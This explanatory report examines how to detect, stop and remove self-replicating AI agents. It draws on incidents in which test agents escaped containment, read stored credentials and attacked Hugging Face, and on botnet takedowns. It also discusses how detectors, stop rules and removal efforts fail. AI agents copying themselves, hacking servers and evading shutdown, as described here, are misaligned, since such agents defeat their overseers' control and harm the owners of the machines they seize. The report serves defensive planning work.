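Suppose unauthorised copying happens in a fleet once a year, and a detector checks for it every hour. The detector catches 99% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the other hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the operator can expect about 44 false alarms and one real one. Only about 2% of the alarms are real, although the detector is right in more than 99% of its checks.

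If every alarm stopped 10,000 agents for an hour, the false alarms would cost about $22 million a year at the earlier estimate of $50 per agent-hour. The operator would probably raise the threshold or turn off the automatic stop long before the real case arrived.

Mistaken stops would be less likely if the first alarm only blocked new agents from starting, and stopping the existing ones required a second, independent signal. If the second signal also detects 99% of real cases and confirms 1% of false alarms, the fleet would stop by mistake about once every two years, and roughly 70% of full stops would be justified. In practice, both signals will sometimes be wrong about the same event, so that share would be lower.

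Operators also switch limits off for good reasons. OpenAI ran its July hacking tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, because blocking attacks would have hidden what the models could do. One of the missing safeguards was a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also found that using its normal coding software and instructions could cut attacks on off-limits systems by more than 99%.

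### Deciding in advance

With pre-authorisation, people decide in advance, when they have time to think, which signals justify a stop, and software carries it out. The futures exchange had done this before 6 May 2010, but Knight's engineers had to work out what to do as the losses mounted.

In the first section, an engineer at a software firm came in one morning to find 1,024 agents. The firm could have set a rule in advance that paused any transfer to an unapproved address at 20 gigabytes until an engineer confirmed it. If the first agent had been sending 119 gigabytes of weights, the rule would have stopped the transfer about a sixth of the way through. It might also have interrupted a colleague's overnight backup to a new storage company, but the backup could have waited until morning.

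The rule also has to cover restarting. A paused agent would resume the same task with the same instructions, whereas a market can reopen after five seconds because new buyers may have arrived. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, agents were back on the internet in about three hours. So it seems sensible to let software stop a fleet but require a person to restart it, preferably one who can say what has changed.

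But an attacker who can fake the signal that triggers an automatic stop can shut down the fleet, so the signal needs protection too.

### What developers have changed since July

OpenAI's new procedure goes part of the way towards pre-authorisation. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the two steps together took the full hour, agents that doubled every 53 minutes would slightly more than double. An hour is much shorter than the delays of the summer, but the procedure still depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI says it is building software to end tests automatically when nobody responds "within a short period of time".

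On 19 July, the 30-minute rule would have required a pause about two hours before the agents read the stored passwords and keys, and about five hours before OpenAI began stopping the tests. But responders didn't connect the alert to the tests until later, so they might not have known what to pause.

OpenAI is also developing a way to halt all tests of one kind, or all agents of one type, across the company. This would help most once responders know which tests or agents are responsible. Until then, they would have to stop more than necessary. They must also prevent new launches, as OpenAI had done for the hacking tests by 20 July.

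Other changes make it harder for agents to get out. In new tests, OpenAI has removed the shared credential that agents used on the package server. It is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and putting two separate layers of network controls around high-risk agents. These include safeguards meant to keep the agents from altering their own restrictions. OpenAI is also adding alarms for unusually large data flows.

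Most of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and much of it was unfinished when the company published it in August. The restrictions failed to contain an agent in the September incident. Anthropic's monitor can block a single action without stopping the agent, and a person still has to act on Hugging Face's faster alerts.

### Raising the number of agents in tested steps

Crawley and Tanaka want developers to limit the size of a fleet of agents before they know whether it is dangerous. Under population pacing, as they call it, a developer would test a small group of agents in a controlled environment and then gradually larger ones. At each size, it would measure how often the agents succeed at hacking or at copying their weights out, how many agents the captured computers could support, and how quickly unauthorised agents get shut down. It would use these figures to estimate the critical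 population size and keep the fleet below it. Each new model would need new estimates, because a population of more capable agents may start growing from a smaller size.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group has to succeed more than 20% of the time to grow. A developer that started with 16 agents and kept doubling the group would measure a success rate of about 12% with 32 agents, 14% with 64, 16% with 128 and 18% with 256. It should stop at 256, because 512 agents would be just over the threshold.

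Testing close to the threshold is expensive. To be fairly confident that the rate for 256 agents is below 20%, the developer would need about 2,000 trials. If each trial took an hour and cost $50 per agent, the total would be about $26 million. With 128 agents, fewer than 400 trials would be enough, at a cost of about $2.5 million. A developer that wanted to run 10,000 agents, as OpenAI did for its mathematics project, would have to show that the threshold was far higher than in this example. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge the expense but think developers should run such tests before deploying fleets of an untested size.

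OpenAI's published plan after the July attack doesn't include a limit on the number of agents. Such a limit would have to count all the agents that can communicate with one another, including through channels that the operator doesn't know about. In July, agents from separate tests found one another through the message board, so a limit on each test would not have applied to the group that formed across them.

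The tests are themselves risky, because the developer would be asking growing numbers of agents to practise breaking into computers. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability that OpenAI believed it had isolated.

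## Why removing every copy gets harder as the number grows

To stop agents that run on other people's machines, responders have to find each copy and get someone to shut it down. Any copy they miss can rebuild the population. Responders can easily miss one even on their own machines, as OpenAI did at first with one version of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

### The arithmetic of missed copies

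Suppose responders miss each copy with probability m, and missing one copy doesn't make them more likely to miss another. The probability that they remove all N copies is

P(all removed) = (1 − m)^N

The table assumes a very thorough team that misses only one copy in a thousand.

| Copies | Chance of removing all of them | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
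| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 10 |

For a 90% chance of removing all 10,000, the team could miss no more than about one copy in 95,000.

If ten copies out of 10,000 survive a removal attempt, they need about ten doublings to reach 10,000 again. That takes nearly nine hours if they double every 53 minutes, and ten days if they double daily. Halving the miss rate would leave five survivors instead of ten, which delays their return to 10,000 by only one doubling.

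A quick second search helps much more. If the team searches again after one doubling, it faces about 20 copies and has a 98% chance of removing them all. If it waits for five doublings, it faces about 320, and the chance falls to 73%. After ten doublings, there are about as many copies as there were before the first search.

This assumes that the second search doesn't miss the same copies for the same reasons. If a copy survived because the machine's owner never reads emails from strangers, it will probably survive the second search too.

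A missed copy can also be sitting in storage, not running. During the Conficker worm outbreak, which began in 2008, some people saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning their computer, then reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. Someone who restores a server from a backup could bring an agent back the same way.

### One action that removes many copies

The formula is accurate only if each copy's chance of being removed is independent of the others, but copies often depend on the same company or service. If 10,000 agents all use one commercial model, and its provider has a 90% chance of cutting them off in time, responders have a 90% chance of stopping all 10,000.

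If the agents are split evenly among five providers, each with the same 90% chance of acting, the chance that all five act is 59%. If one provider fails to act, 2,000 agents remain, and they need just over two doublings to return to 10,000. If the agents instead run on 10,000 machines with different owners, and each owner has a 90% chance of acting, about 1,000 agents will almost certainly survive. The average number of survivors is 1,000 in all three cases, but complete removal is likely only when many agents share a provider.

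| What the agents share | What can stop them | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial model | The provider cancels their keys | Agents that can switch to another model |
| A cloud company | The company closes their accounts | Agents hosted elsewhere |
| A way of paying for servers | A bank or payment company freezes the account | Agents on servers they have already paid for or hijacked |
| A software flaw | Owners install a repair | Copies already running, until someone removes them |
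| A website that supplies the weights | The website removes the file | Copies that already have the weights |

Copies of an agent that carries its own weights may not share anything that defenders could shut off to stop them all. Air and colleagues found that in most successful runs, the new copy needed nothing from outside once the transfer had finished. In their demonstration across four countries, the servers came from three companies, and the agents used a different weakness to enter each new server. Closing one company's accounts would have stopped at most two of the four agents, and fixing one weakness would have blocked only one of the three break-ins.

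Agents that depend on a commercial model are also easier to detect. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They consider traffic to the few companies that run leading models the most reliable sign currently available, because an agent has to contact one of these companies each time it uses the model. An agent that runs its own model doesn't send this traffic.

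Bollinger and colleagues expect capable agents to keep depending on the companies that make the leading models, because those models are better than the alternatives. That seems plausible for the hardest tasks, but less so for replication. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, left a working model as often as GPT-5.4 did. Bollinger and colleagues also think outsiders are unlikely to spot an AI system copying itself across servers unless regulators can see the hosting companies' private data.

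### What happened when people tried to remove botnets

No one has had to remove a large population of AI agents from other people's machines. The closest precedent is the removal of botnets, and Conficker is one of the best-documented cases.

Copies of the Conficker worm looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses, and the list changed every day. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to control the whole botnet. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list and began registering the addresses first. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), one small company initially did much of this with its own money. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed a group to take over the work.

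Some shared services helped a lot. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) describes how OpenDNS, a service that looks up web addresses for its users, blocked a year's worth of Conficker's addresses in advance. Every infected computer that used OpenDNS lost contact with those addresses without its owner having to do anything.

Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under about 110 national and general endings, such as .in or .com. Defenders had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

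Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 addresses. If defenders had missed one address that the author controlled, about 1% of the machines would have contacted it that day, or 10,000 out of a million. The new version could also pass updates directly between machines, so those 10,000 could have updated others.

The blocking mostly worked, although the author still moved nearly a million machines to the new version. In April, someone used that version to install fake antivirus software. But cutting off the author didn't remove the worm from infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, the older versions were still on between five and thirteen million computers. That number had stopped growing, but clean-up efforts didn't seem to be reducing it. The number of addresses with the newer version fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

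If responders removed 65% of 10,000 agents, the remaining 3,500 would need one and a half doublings to recover, which would take about 80 minutes at 53 minutes per doubling. Reducing infections from the newer version of Conficker by 65% took eight months.

Earlier in 2008, the security company FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye kept the botnet's operators out for about two weeks, but then couldn't afford to continue, and they regained control.

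The Mirai botnet included about 600,000 routers, cameras and similar devices at its peak in 2016. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but if the device had a weak password, the botnet could reinfect it within minutes. In December 2017, three men pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. By then they had published its code, and other people were using it to build their own botnets.

The removal of PlugX, which ended in January 2025, was more successful. PlugX was spying software, and one version spread through USB drives. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over an address that infected machines still contacted for instructions. About 2.5 million internet addresses contacted it over six months. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which French authorities began sending in July 2024. The FBI used the same command to clean about 4,258 computers and networks in the United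 States.

| Botnet | Who had to cooperate | Time | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | FireEye, Microsoft and address registries | About two weeks of blocking | The authors lost contact with their machines | They regained control |
| Conficker, older versions | Microsoft, ICANN, registries and security companies | More than a year | The author mostly lost control, but few owners cleaned their machines | Millions of machines stayed infected |
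| Conficker, newer version | The same, plus registries in over 100 countries | Under three weeks to organise, eight months to shrink | A fall of roughly two thirds | Hundreds of thousands of addresses remained |
| Mirai | Police, device makers and owners | Over a year to convict the creators | The creators stopped, but there was no complete clean-up | Others reused the code |
| PlugX | Sekoia, French authorities, the FBI and US courts | About five months for the US part | Thousands of US machines cleaned | Infected USB drives could bring it back |

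These results probably make removing agents look easier than it would be. Without its author, Conficker mostly waited for instructions. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reported that the worm was still on infected machines two years after it appeared, but its author couldn't use them as a botnet. An agent with its own weights and a goal doesn't need instructions, so cutting off whoever launched it wouldn't stop it. Agents are also unlikely to have a command that deletes them unless someone builds one in.

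### Acting across borders within hours

Responders who find an agent on a foreign server have to identify the company that hosts it and convince the company that the report is real. The company can then close the account under its terms of service, often within hours. Asking the company to act voluntarily is probably the only approach fast enough for agents whose numbers double in less than an hour.

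If the company refuses, responders need a court or another authority with power over it. An American judge can issue an emergency order against an American company within days or less, without first hearing the other side. That order doesn't automatically bind a company in another country, and formal requests for legal help between governments often take months. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, run 24-hour contact points, but these mostly help police get advice and preserve evidence. The contact points can't order every cloud company in a country to shut down a server.

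The PlugX operation had a working deletion command but still needed nine US warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, and these warrants covered only machines in the United States.

Conficker's defenders ran into similar problems. According to SecurityWeek, a news site, the registries for national address endings generally had no formal ties to ICANN and had to follow local law. Some wouldn't block addresses without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a one-day wait could hinder the response, because the worm used a new list of addresses every day. In one day, agents that double daily would double once, while agents that double every 53 minutes would double 27 times unless they ran out of machines first.

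Responders sometimes couldn't reach the right person. ICANN's staff found that some registries' contact details were wrong or led to someone with no authority to act.

ICANN later created a faster process for registries that need permission to break their contracts during an emergency. This removes one source of delay, but it helps only registries that want to act. A similar agreement among cloud companies could settle in advance what evidence justifies closing an account and who handles urgent requests at night.

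### Emergency plans for uncontrolled AI

Researchers have called for government plans since at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* included loss of control among the threats the US government should prepare for. In February 2025, China added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to its national emergency plan, which also covers earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The addition shows that officials take the risk seriously, but it doesn't specify which servers a cloud company should turn off.

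*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it. The report found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree on when to alert others, practise doing so, and prepare containment measures that work quickly.

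Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, tested how American policymakers might react. In four exercises, groups of 11 to 14 people, including researchers and current and former officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading around the world.

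The players struggled most with not knowing who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If the agents were acting on their own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't easily do both, but they could agree on some measures that made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

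The players also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down specific systems, and said it had no detailed plan for doing so. The researchers wrote the scenario, so the exercises aren't evidence of how likely it is. But they suggest that officials would spend part of the available time working out what they could do.

### Shutting down the internet and other last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly on its own. It considers them only for an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens human survival or the US government, and leaves out smaller measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

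One way to attack the computers running the agents is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Data centres might survive, because a metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. If the pulse destroyed the power grid but some agents survived, people would find it even harder to fight them.

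Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but would still do severe harm. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the main servers of the system that translates names into numerical addresses. Turning these servers off would have little effect at first, because other computers keep copies of their information. After about a day, most lookups would probably fail, but agents could still contact any machine whose numerical address they had saved.

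A government could instead try to cut the physical connections. There are more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the agents from spreading and communicating. Responders would still have to remove every copy and organise this without the internet.

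The third option is to release other AI programs against the agents. Some could occupy computing power so that the agents couldn't use it, and others could find and delete copies. Vermeer considers these programs more promising than the other two options, but nobody has shown that they would work. The programs would also have to break into other people's machines and spread by themselves, so people could lose control of them too.

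He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. For the latter, it recommends investing immediately in making systems harder for an AI to attack, since a response after such an incident couldn't restore control.

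### Why a few survivors may be manageable

Agents need scarce hardware, which could make large numbers of them easier to detect. Ten thousand copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would occupy 20,000 H100s, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owners would probably notice someone else using them. The hardware requirement is well established, but nobody has tested how quickly owners would notice. Smaller models can also run on cheaper machines.

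Large transfers of weights may also give agents away, though downloads of public models stand out less.

Defenders can use AI as well, as Hugging Face's staff did to read the attackers' logs. That is good evidence that AI can speed up an investigation, but weaker evidence that it can speed up removal, because understanding an attack doesn't give anyone permission to enter a stranger's computer. One lasting advantage for defenders, which Vermeer also mentions, is that they can use whole data centres openly, while the agents have to steal or buy computing power wherever they can.

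A few surviving agents may also do little harm. The Conficker worm stayed on millions of computers without causing the catastrophe some experts had feared. Ten agents would have far less computing power than 10,000. They might also be too few to grow if they depended on cooperation, as in Crawley and Tanaka's example. But ten agents would still be dangerous if each could break into a hospital's systems, even if they multiplied slowly.

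Responders can therefore gain a lot by making it harder for surviving agents to spread, even if they can't find every one. Some in the group that fought Conficker thought that cleaning every machine had never been realistic, but the group wished it had put more effort into cleaning from the start. If repairs and faster detection limited each agent to half a new copy on average before being removed, ten survivors would produce about ten more copies in total before dying out.
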